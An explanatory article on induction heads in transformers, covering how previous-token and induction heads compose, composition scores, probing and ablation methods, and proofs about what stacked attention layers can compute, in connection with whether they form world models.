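# Induction heads and whether composing them gives transformers approximate models of the world

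## What induction heads, in-context learning and world models are

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and raises the probability of whatever came next there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic discovered induction heads while analyzing one- and two-layer transformers, and described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A single head does a kind of copying, but a larger hypothesis is that stacks of these heads, each using the results of earlier ones, infer the rules, hidden states or map behind a sequence, and so form an approximate model of the world that produced it.

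### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models Elhage and colleagues studied) a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9. The training objective does not refer to rules or maps, so any representation of them that a network acquires is a by-product of predicting tokens.

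Inside the network, each position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. The network then applies its layers in order (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so that output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

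An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head chooses earlier positions to read from and copies information from them. It does so with three vectors, each a linear function of the residual stream: a query $q_i$ at the position $i$ that is doing the reading, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at every position $j$ that it could read from, which means position $i$ itself and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position:

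$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The head then averages the values with these weights, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. Queries and keys thus settle where the head reads, and values settle what it carries away.

Heads in later layers read a stream that earlier heads have already written to, so their queries, keys or values can contain information from elsewhere in the text. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and induction depends on it. In the first layer, the key at a position reflects only that position's token and its place in the sequence. A first-layer head can therefore find an earlier "cat", but cannot pick out the token that came after it. Two layers make this possible. A previous-token head writes into each position which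 token came just before it, and an induction head in a later layer attends to positions where that preceding token matches the current one. Together they form an induction circuit.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write this behaviour as [A][B] … [A] → [B], and illustrate it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …". The current token, A, is the second "cat", and B is "sat", which followed the first "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to "sat" and makes it more probable as the next token. Once "sat" has been added to the text, the same operation makes "on" more probable, and the model can repeat the whole sentence this way. The name comes from inductive reasoning, because the head treats the fact that B followed A before as evidence that B will probably follow A again.

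The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues use random tokens to identify induction heads. They show a model a random sequence twice, so that knowledge of English can't help. They then look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean any improvement in prediction that comes from information in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. They measure it in two ways, and what induction heads can explain depends a lot on which measure they use.

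One measure of in-context learning, used by Olsson and colleagues, is how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. By the 50th token, the model already has enough text to tell the language and the type of document. Names, phrases and formatting recur in most texts, so a head that completes repeated patterns should lower the loss on later tokens almost by definition.

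The other measure is few-shot learning of a task. The prompt contains a few worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, and then a new English word. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used ten examples per prompt and scored the model's accuracy on an answer that appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the model could not get it by literal copying. In the 12 language models they tested, different heads mattered for the two measures, and they proposed calling the loss measure "token-loss difference" to stop people confusing the two. A finding that induction heads lower the loss late in a text is therefore weak evidence that they let a model learn a task from examples.

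### What counts as a world model

The phrase "world model" has several meanings, and people often argue past one another because of it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that an experimenter can check. Let $w$ be the state of some world, such as the position on a game board. The network receives an observation of it, such as the list of moves so far, and this produces activations $z$ inside the network. The network contains a model of that world if there is a simple function $g$ of the activations that agrees with a simple description $\varphi$ of the world itself:

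$$g(z) = \varphi(w).$$

$\varphi(w)$ could be the contents of every square on the board. The function $g$ has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the board from the moves by itself, and we would then learn little about the network from its success.

This equation covers only whether the structure can be recovered. A network might encode the board in one part of its activations and compute its predictions from another. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes two tests in its definition. An experimenter must be able to recover the relevant property of the world from the network's internal representations, and those representations must contribute causally to the network's predictions.

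Li and colleagues give an example that passes both. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained an older type of network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. The neuron is a very small world model. It represents one fact about the writer, and the network uses that fact when generating text, although the fact does not determine which character comes next.

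A purely behavioural test checks only whether the outputs are right. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Wrong outputs may also be a poor guide to whether a system has a world model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that a transformer that makes illegal turns in Manhattan still contains a faithful street map. Most evidence about machine cognition is still behavioural. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), evidence from the internals of language models is strongest for world models, though only in narrow domains such as board games.

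Li and colleagues count a structure as learned only if an equally simple function could not extract it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so finding geography in a language model's activations does not by itself show that the network learned it. Li and colleagues also expect the equation to hold only approximately in practice. They think many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb, so the question of whether a network has a world model can have a partial answer.

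### Probes and ablation

A linear probe is a linear function fitted to predict some quantity, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't fitted to, a linear function is enough to recover that quantity from the activations.

A probe cannot show that the network uses the quantity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping certain activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A successful probe also doesn't identify a unique location for the information, because many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, as *Causality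 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. The probe may also have merely fitted noise. To check for this, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training the same kind of probe on random labels as a baseline and seeing how much of the accuracy remains.

Ablation means switching off or masking part of a network and measuring how the output changes. To ablate an attention head, experimenters usually replace its output with zero or with its average over a dataset. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that using the average is less likely to push the network into states that never occur in normal operation.

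If removing part of a network lowers its performance, the network was relying on that part in some way, but this doesn't show what the part computes or that its role is specific to the task. In a copying experiment, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found five heads, out of 144, whose removal did more damage than removing random heads or other heads from the same layers. Even then, the evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was not robust. The comparison with matched heads is essential because removing almost any part of a network can do some harm.

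When removing heads does little damage, the result is even harder to interpret. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for this. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. An experimenter who saw only that small change would conclude that the three heads hardly mattered.

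Experimenters can combine the methods to run both tests for a world model. They fit a probe, take the direction $w$ in the activations that the probe relies on, and subtract it from the activation vector $h$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If removing the direction a probe found worsens predictions more than removing an unrelated direction does, the network was probably using that direction. Matsutani and colleagues use this test, refitting the probe and repeating the removal many times because one pass can leave some of the same information behind.

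### Structure in the weights and structure from the prompt

A structural prior is an assumption about the form of the data, such as which items are neighbours, that a network has before it processes a particular input. Engineers sometimes build one in, for example by giving a weather model the geometry of its grid. A transformer can also learn one in training.

In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on cellular automata, which are grids of cells where a rule sets each cell's next state from the current states of its neighbours. The neighbourhood stayed the same throughout training, but each sequence followed a newly sampled rule, and the network received no coordinates. The weights can therefore store which cells are neighbours, but the network has to infer the rule from each sequence.

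The prior greatly reduces how much the network has to infer. In the simplest case, a cell's next state depends on three cells, each with two possible states, so a network that has the neighbourhood only needs to fill in a table of eight entries. Without the neighbourhood, the next state in a row of 16 cells could depend on any of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ arrangements of the row. At most a few of these would appear twice in a sequence of ordinary length, so an induction head that matched whole rows would almost never find a match.

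Matsutani and colleagues give language models a random walk over a grid whose squares are labelled with the names of fruits, and they shuffle the names for each prompt. The model's weights cannot store in advance that apple is next to orange in a particular grid, so the model has to infer this from the walk. General familiarity with grids could still help, so stored and inferred structure may both contribute to a single prediction.

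### The hypothesis as four claims

The idea that composed induction heads give transformers approximate world models bundles together claims that need different evidence:

1. Induction circuits recall what followed before.
2. Stacked heads can match on computed features as well as on tokens.
3. Such stacks amount to an approximate model of the process behind the data.
4. Transformers trained on spatial data acquire its structure in this way.

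Recall is the easiest to establish because, in a small enough network, researchers can identify the operation from the weights and then check it by ablation.

Matching on features means completing [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A. In Olsson and colleagues' translation example, the head finds the word that followed the current word's foreign counterpart and promotes that word's translation. In a cellular automaton, the feature would be the pattern of neighbouring cells. A mathematical construction can show that a transformer is able to do this by giving weights that work. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether training ever produces such weights.

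Most of the disagreement is about the step from matching to modelling. Suppose "cat" has occurred ten times in a text, followed seven times by "sat". A head that spreads its attention evenly over all ten successors gives "sat" a weight of 0.7, which estimates the probability that "sat" follows "cat". Such a statistical induction head partly models a process in which each token depends only on the one before. It is not enough when the process has a hidden state, such as the position of a walker when the text lists only the walker's moves. The network then has to represent two different routes to the same corner as leading to the same place. Evidence for a world model in this stronger sense has to come from applying the tests of recovery and use to structure that is not visible in the tokens.

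The spatial claim also covers how the map arises. A probe may find an accurate map in a transformer whose MLP layers did most of the computation that produced it, which would be evidence for a world model but not for this account of its origin. The experimenter also has to show that the map depends on the matching heads, for instance by showing that it degrades when they and their backups are removed.

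## How two attention heads complete a repeated pattern

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by studying transformers small enough to understand from their weights. These models had at most two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer, and no MLPs. In their analysis, they also ignored layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream whenever a layer reads it. The only nonlinear step left inside the model is the softmax that turns scores into attention weights. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the model's logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities) are a sum of terms, one for each path from an input token to the prediction.

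In a one-layer model, each path through a head involves three tokens: an earlier one, the current one, and a next token whose logit changes. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" raise the logit of "mind". Most of the heads copy. In one model, 10 of the 12 raised the logit of whatever token they attended to. But where a one-layer head attends depends only on the current token, the earlier token and their positions, so it copies tokens to places where they would be plausible in ordinary text. Researchers have since proved that a single layer cannot perform induction unless it is very large.

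### The circuit step by step

Take the text "The cat sat down. The", and ignore capitals and punctuation. The vocabulary has four tokens (the, cat, sat, down), and the model should predict "cat". Put a start marker at position 0, as real models often do, and represent it by zeros. Each position's residual stream has twelve entries in three blocks of four:

- The token block holds the current token as a one-hot vector, so "the" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0).
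- The tag block is empty at first, and will hold the preceding token.
- The output block is also empty at first, and will hold the prediction.

First, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, whatever the tokens are. Elhage and colleagues' models make this easy by adding wave-like position signals to the inputs of the queries and keys. Shifting such a signal by one position is a rotation, so a fixed set of weights can pick out the previous position. The head then copies the previous position's token block into the current position's tag block. "Cat" now carries the tag "the", and "sat" carries the tag "cat".

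The induction head comes in the next layer. At the final "the", its query reads the token block. The keys read the tag blocks. Let the score be 5 times the dot product of query and key, where 5 is an arbitrary choice that includes the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$. Only one tag matches:

| Position | Token | Tag | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | the | none | 0 | 0.007 |
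| 2 | cat | the | 5 | 0.967 |
| 3 | sat | cat | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | down | sat | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | the | down | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on position 2 is $e^5/(e^5+5) = 148.4/153.4 = 0.967$. The value path then copies the token blocks, averaged with these weights, into the output block at position 5. In the order (the, cat, sat, down), the result is

$$(0.013,\ 0.967,\ 0.007,\ 0.007).$$

If the model's last step multiplies these numbers by 5 to get logits and applies a softmax, "cat" gets a probability of about 0.98 and the other three get about 0.008 each.

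The head attended to position 2 because of the tag there, and "cat" mattered only once the value path copied it. We could swap in any other tokens and get the same numbers. If the current token had never occurred before, all the scores would be zero and this toy head would spread its attention evenly. Trained induction heads instead attend to the start marker in that case and write almost nothing.

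### The same circuit in matrices

A head's query and key weights always act together, and so do its value and output weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore combine them into two matrices,

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the attention score before scaling is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$. The head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at position $i$.

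By the second layer, $x_j$ is a sum of the embedding of token $j$ and whatever the first-layer heads wrote. Write $t_j$ for the one-hot vector of token $j$ and $W_E$ for the embedding matrix. The previous-token head has contributed $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\, t_{j-1}$, so the induction head's score contains the term

$$t_i^{\top}\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

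$W$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the change in score for one pairing of the current token with the token just before position $j$. If the diagonal entries are large, the head attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current token. In the worked example, $W$ is 5 times the identity matrix.

Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$, where the tensor product $\otimes$ lists three separate operations. $\text{Id}$ means the query uses information from its own position. $A^{h_{-1}}$, the attention pattern of the previous-token head, means the key uses information from one position back, which is the central trick of the circuit. $W$ turns the pair of tokens into a score. A head can also match on longer contexts with a term such as $A^{h_{-1}} \otimes A^{h_{-2}} \otimes W$, which compares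 the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate. In some other two-layer models, a first-layer head attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably to supply this term.

### Key, query and value composition

The previous-token head affects the induction head through the induction head's keys, so this is key composition. An earlier head's output can also feed into a later head's queries or values.

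*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies value and query composition in GPT-2 small, using the circuit that identifies Mary as the person John gave the drink to. One head detects that "John" is a repeat. An inhibition head carries this information to the end of the sentence, which is value composition because the earlier head has changed what the inhibition head moves. The signal then enters the query of a mover head, which is query composition, and the mover head attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

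Induction can also use query composition. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head uses that position in its query, shifted forward by one, and attends there. This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 adds but the models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed do not.

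Value composition produces what Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads. If head $h_1$ moves information from one position to another and head $h_2$ then moves it again, the pair behaves like a single head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$, and the product of the two output-value matrices, in the same order, determines what it writes.

Two previous-token heads in a row make a virtual head that reads from two positions back. Similarly, a head that finds the subject of a clause, combined with one that finds the previous clause, could find the subject of the previous clause. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its 144 heads allow 9,504 possible virtual heads made from two heads in different layers.

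Virtual heads contributed little in the small two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues recorded all the attention patterns, then reran the model with those patterns fixed while controlling how many heads in succession could pass information along. Allowing paths through two heads lowered the loss only slightly compared with paths through one. They suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models. The experiment does not measure how much key and query composition contribute, because fixing the attention patterns leaves the effects of both in place. These two kinds of composition are probably more important to the idea that stacked heads infer structure, since they let a later head choose where to read using something an earlier head computed.

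### Measuring composition

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score from the weights alone. For key composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\ \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For query composition one transposes $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and for value composition one replaces it with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. The score is high if the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to.

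In the worked example, $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ contains four ones and has norm 2, while $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}$ contains four fives and has norm 10. Their product also has norm 10, so the key composition score is $10/(10 \times 2) = 0.5$. The query and value scores are zero because the previous-token head writes only to the tag block, and the induction head's queries and values read only the token block.

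The trained two-layer model looked much like this. After subtracting the score expected from random matrices, Elhage and colleagues found that only key composition was significant, and all of it came from a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads that read from it were the induction heads. Most of the other heads did not compose and behaved like heads in a one-layer model.

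The figure behind this finding was later corrected. The software had multiplied the matrices in a different order to save time. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to induction circuits and filter out other kinds of composition. The corrected figure still shows the link from the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition than first reported. Mainly, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

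The score is also imprecise. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, computed it for a publicly available two-layer attention-only model. They expected high scores between the strongest induction head and each of two previous-token heads, but only one of those pairs scored high, and many unrelated pairs scored fairly high too. This is partly because the score favours directions in which the weights are large. Two heads that share 64 directions equally can score at most $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, while two heads that share a single dominant direction can score close to 1. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose measuring how much the two sets of directions overlap, regardless of strength, and this measure was high for exactly the two expected pairs.

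The problem gets worse in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that heads in GPT-2 small with known interactions did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The signal became clear when they split each head's matrix into 64 components that each write in a single direction. One component of an inhibition head then scored five standard deviations above that head's average. This worked for their examples of query and value composition, but they found no such low-dimensional channel for key composition between previous-token and induction heads. That may be because a tag has to distinguish thousands of possible tokens, whereas a signal to avoid a name can fit in one dimension.

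### Tests of the mechanism

If the circuit works as described, it should complete patterns that were not in the model's training data. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token.

Researchers now summarize this behaviour in a prefix-matching score. For $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again, it is the average attention that a head pays to the correct position:

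$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\; i+1}.$$

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads purely by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, so a head can meet the definition through different mechanisms, such as the pointer arithmetic in GPT-2. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a former researcher at Redwood Research complains that people citing the work often confuse this definition with another, which describes a mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. People who report induction heads in a large language model have usually established only the behaviour.

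A second test uses the weights. The theory requires the matching matrix $W$ to give high scores to identical tokens and the copying matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_U$ converts the stream into logits, to make each token raise its own logit. Each matrix has a row and a column for every token, about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to inspect by eye, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the copying matrix is a mixture of tokens whose effect on the logits is a multiple of the same mixture. That multiple is the eigenvalue, and if it is positive, the mixture promotes itself. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but for every induction head in the model, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive.

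Choosing these heads for their large key composition did not guarantee that the matching matrix would have positive eigenvalues, because the composition score does not depend on sign. The matrix could have been just as large with negative eigenvalues, in which case the heads would have avoided repeats.

Positive eigenvalues show copying on average, and there can be exceptions for individual tokens. With two tokens, the matrix

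$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and treat the statistic as strong evidence because it agrees with manual inspection.

Together, these tests make a good case that training produced the circuit, at least in this model, but it is less certain how far the finding extends. Olsson and colleagues point out that the 2021 paper fully worked through only one induction head. They have since done the same for others in small attention-only models, but could not do it for models with MLP layers. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies a stricter test to another two-layer attention-only model by replacing activations that a proposed explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour persists. It identifies which components matter but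 does not fully specify what they compute.

### Fuzzy matching

The circuit does not require an exact match. Suppose the text is "The cat sat down. A", and that $W$ has an entry of 4 for the pair "a" and "the", because the model represents the two articles similarly. "A" has not occurred before, but the score at "cat" is now 4, and the attention weight there is $e^4/(e^4+5) = 0.92$. The head predicts "cat" almost as strongly as it did after an exact match.

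Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts the outcome of a new case from the most similar past cases. Each earlier position $j$ supplies one past case, in which $t_{j-1}$ was the situation and $t_j$ was the outcome. The head's prediction is

$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,s(t_i,\, t_{j-1})}\; t_j}{\sum_j e^{\,s(t_i,\, t_{j-1})}},$$

where $s$ measures similarity. As with any nearest-neighbour method, predictions should improve as the text supplies more cases. And $s$ does not have to compare tokens. Earlier layers may have written other features into the stream, such as the grammatical role of a word, and the head can match on those with the same kind of weights. This is how a mechanism for copying might respond to the structure of a situation that it has never met word for word.

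In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced one such head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. In a poem, the head attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared earlier, so exact matching could not explain this. The queries and keys matched on the vowel sound at the end of the line. The head then copied the line break literally, as an ordinary induction head would.

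This head's fuzzy matching is only half of what analogy requires, because the output has to change too. In translation, the output-value matrix might convert a French word into an English one itself, or the head might copy a meaning that both languages share and leave later layers to turn it into a word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) supports a version of the second possibility, with "concept induction" heads that copy the meanings of words and separate heads that copy tokens verbatim. How common fuzzy matching is in large language models, and how much of their in-context learning it explains, are separate questions that need evidence from those models.

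### The limit on vector width

The worked example gave every token its own entry in each of three blocks. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 150,000 entries, but the residual stream in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically has 768. At "cat", the stream has to fit both "cat" and the tag "the" into those 768 dimensions. Each head's value path is narrower still, with only 64 dimensions, so the copying matrix has rank 64 at most. A matrix that copied each of 50,000 tokens without affecting any other would need rank 50,000. This is a real objection to the claim that induction works whatever A and B are.

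There are two proposals for how the circuit might cope. In one of them, the token B occupies only part of the stream, and the previous-token head writes a compressed copy of A into the part that B leaves free. The induction head then carries a compressed copy of B to the end of the text. In the other, the previous-token head subtracts A, so that the stream at B's position contains B − A. The induction head can still detect A there, with a negative sign, and it moves the whole difference to the current position. The current token is A, so the stream there already contains A, and the sum is

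$$(B - A) + A = B.$$

With subtraction, the circuit doesn't have to keep A and B in separate parts of the residual stream. But subtraction doesn't widen the value path, so both proposals still depend on heavy compression.

Compressing A does little harm and may help with fuzzy matching. Compressing B matters more, but the model can still predict B correctly without a perfect copy, provided B gets a larger boost than any other token. If 50,000 tokens had random directions in 64 dimensions, the one closest to B would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with it, so it would get only about half of B's boost. Several induction heads could also carry different parts of B.

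Measurements in a small two-layer attention-only model are consistent with this account of imperfect copying. For nearly all tokens, the model gave B a higher probability after A if B had followed A earlier than if the same preceding tokens were shuffled. The effect was much stronger for some tokens than for others, and tokens with output vectors close to B's gained about half as much as B did. The results do not settle how the compression works. The circuit's success varied about equally with the identity of A and the identity of B. If the circuit kept A and B in separate parts of the stream, its success should depend more on B, because only B has to survive the copying.

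## What proofs show that stacked attention layers can compute

Elhage and colleagues worked out what operation trained weights perform. Theorists instead start with an operation and either construct weights that perform it or prove that no weights can. Several of the proofs below assume that a model can apply arbitrary functions to the vector at a single position. This assumption makes impossibility results stronger, because they hold even for a model with unrealistically powerful parts, but it makes constructions weaker, because a real network may not have those parts.

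### Why one layer has to be very large

An induction head relies on a tag that an earlier layer wrote. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a model without that earlier layer has to grow with the text. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits in each number. If a one-layer transformer performs induction correctly on every sequence of $n$ tokens, then

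$$hmp \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c > 0$, even if there are only three different tokens. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed however long the sequence is, and $p$ only has to grow in proportion to $\log n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so the message has to settle all of them, which takes at least $k$ bits. Now suppose that they write a sequence together:

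$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2\, \dots\, e_k\, f_k\ ?$$

Alice fills in her bits. Bob puts a question mark at $e_{i^*}$ and a 0 at every other $e$. The final question mark has occurred only once earlier, immediately before $f_{i^*}$, so a transformer that performs induction outputs the bit Bob needs.

In a single layer, each key and value depends on one token and its position. The head's output at the end is a ratio of two sums over positions, and each sum splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's. Alice can calculate her parts and send them to Bob, who can finish the calculation. For $h$ heads this takes roughly $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$. The argument fails with a second layer because, once a previous-token head has run, the key at $f_i$ also depends on $e_i$, and the sums no longer separate.

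The theorem describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with the length of the text, and models of ordinary size can satisfy the inequality. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers give $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, so the theorem doesn't rule out one-layer induction on a text of a few thousand tokens. The evidence that small one-layer models fail in practice comes from experiments by Bietti and colleagues, cited by Sanford and colleagues, in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on an induction task that two-layer transformers could learn.

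*Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) studies a simpler kind of lookup, in which the model reads a list of $n$ bits followed by a number $i$ and has to output the $i$-th bit. One attention layer of fixed size is enough, because the head only has to find a position. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size, cannot do it with any fixed number of small layers. Attention is good at recall, but a single small layer lacks the previous-token tag that induction needs.

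### Matching the last k tokens with two layers

One token is often too little context to predict the next. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the probabilities for the next token depend on the last $k$ tokens. The natural estimate from a single text is a ratio of counts:

$$\hat\pi(s) = \frac{\text{times } s \text{ followed the current } k \text{ tokens}}{\text{earlier occurrences of those } k \text{ tokens}}.$$

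For $k = 1$, a statistical induction head computes this ratio. For larger $k$, previous constructions used either two layers with $k$ heads or three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for every $k$.

The idea is easiest to see in an intermediate version of the proof, which has two heads in the first layer. For $k = 2$, the first head mixes the current token and the one before it, with weights 1/4 and 3/4. The second head does the same one step further back, so it mixes the two tokens before the current one. In general, the weights are proportional to powers of 3, and every ordering of the last $k$ tokens gives a different mixture. The second-layer head then compares the first head's mixture at the end of the text with the second head's mixture at every earlier position, using cosine similarity.

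Suppose the text ends in "a b", which gives a mixture of 3/4 a and 1/4 b. Earlier positions then score as follows:

| Two tokens before the position | Mixture (a, b) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| a b | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.00 |
| a a | (1, 0) | 0.95 |
| b a | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.60 |
| b b | (0, 1) | 0.32 |

Only an exact match scores 1. If the head multiplies these similarities by a large number before the softmax, nearly all its attention goes to exact matches, split equally among them, and the average of the tokens it reads there is the ratio of counts. The multiplier has to be about 90 here for "a b" to get a hundred times the weight of "a a". The gap between an exact match and the closest non-match shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, so the proof allows the number of bits per parameter to grow with $k$ as well as with the logarithm of the text's length.

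This estimator is close to optimal for chains whose transition probabilities were drawn uniformly at random. The best prediction for those chains adds one to every count. With two possible tokens, if one followed seven of ten matches, the best prediction for it would be 8/12, or 0.67, instead of the estimator's 0.70. But the estimator needs matches, and with four tokens and $k = 5$ there are already 1,024 possible contexts.

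The construction leaves open whether training would find these weights. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds them, but the proof covers only chains of order one in a simplified model, so for longer contexts the evidence has to come from experiments on trained transformers. Some processes also have no finite order. For example, whether a light is on can depend on every press of the switch since the text began, so a model that sees only the last $k$ tokens can't reliably determine whether it is on.

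### Eight hops in five layers

A model can also use the token it recalls as the next thing to look up. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky call this $k$-hop induction. A hop goes from position $i$ to the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token:

$$\text{find}(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i \,\}.$$

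The task is to make $k$ hops and output the token reached. For example, in "baebcabebdea", the last token is "a", and "b" followed the previous "a", so the one-hop answer is "b". Then "c" followed the most recent "b" before that one, so the two-hop answer is "c".

A network that made one hop per layer would need nine layers for eight hops, including the layer for the previous-token head. Five layers are enough, as the following text of 17 tokens shows:

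h i g h f g e f d e c d b c a b **a**

The input consists of eight pairs and then a query. From the final "a", the hops lead to b, c, d, e, f, g, h and i. In layer 1, a previous-token head writes the preceding token into each position. In layer 2, an induction head finds where one hop from each position would lead and stores the destination as a pointer. This happens at all positions at once, before it is clear which of them will matter.

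In layer 3, position 17 follows its pointer to position 16 and copies the pointer stored there, which leads to position 14. It now has a pointer that covers two hops. Every other position has done the same. So in layer 4, position 17 can go to position 14 and copy a two-hop pointer, giving four hops, and layer 5 doubles the distance again:

| Position | Token | 1 hop (layer 2) | 2 hops (layer 3) | 4 hops (layer 4) | 8 hops (layer 5) |
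|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | a | 16 | 14 | 10 | **2** |
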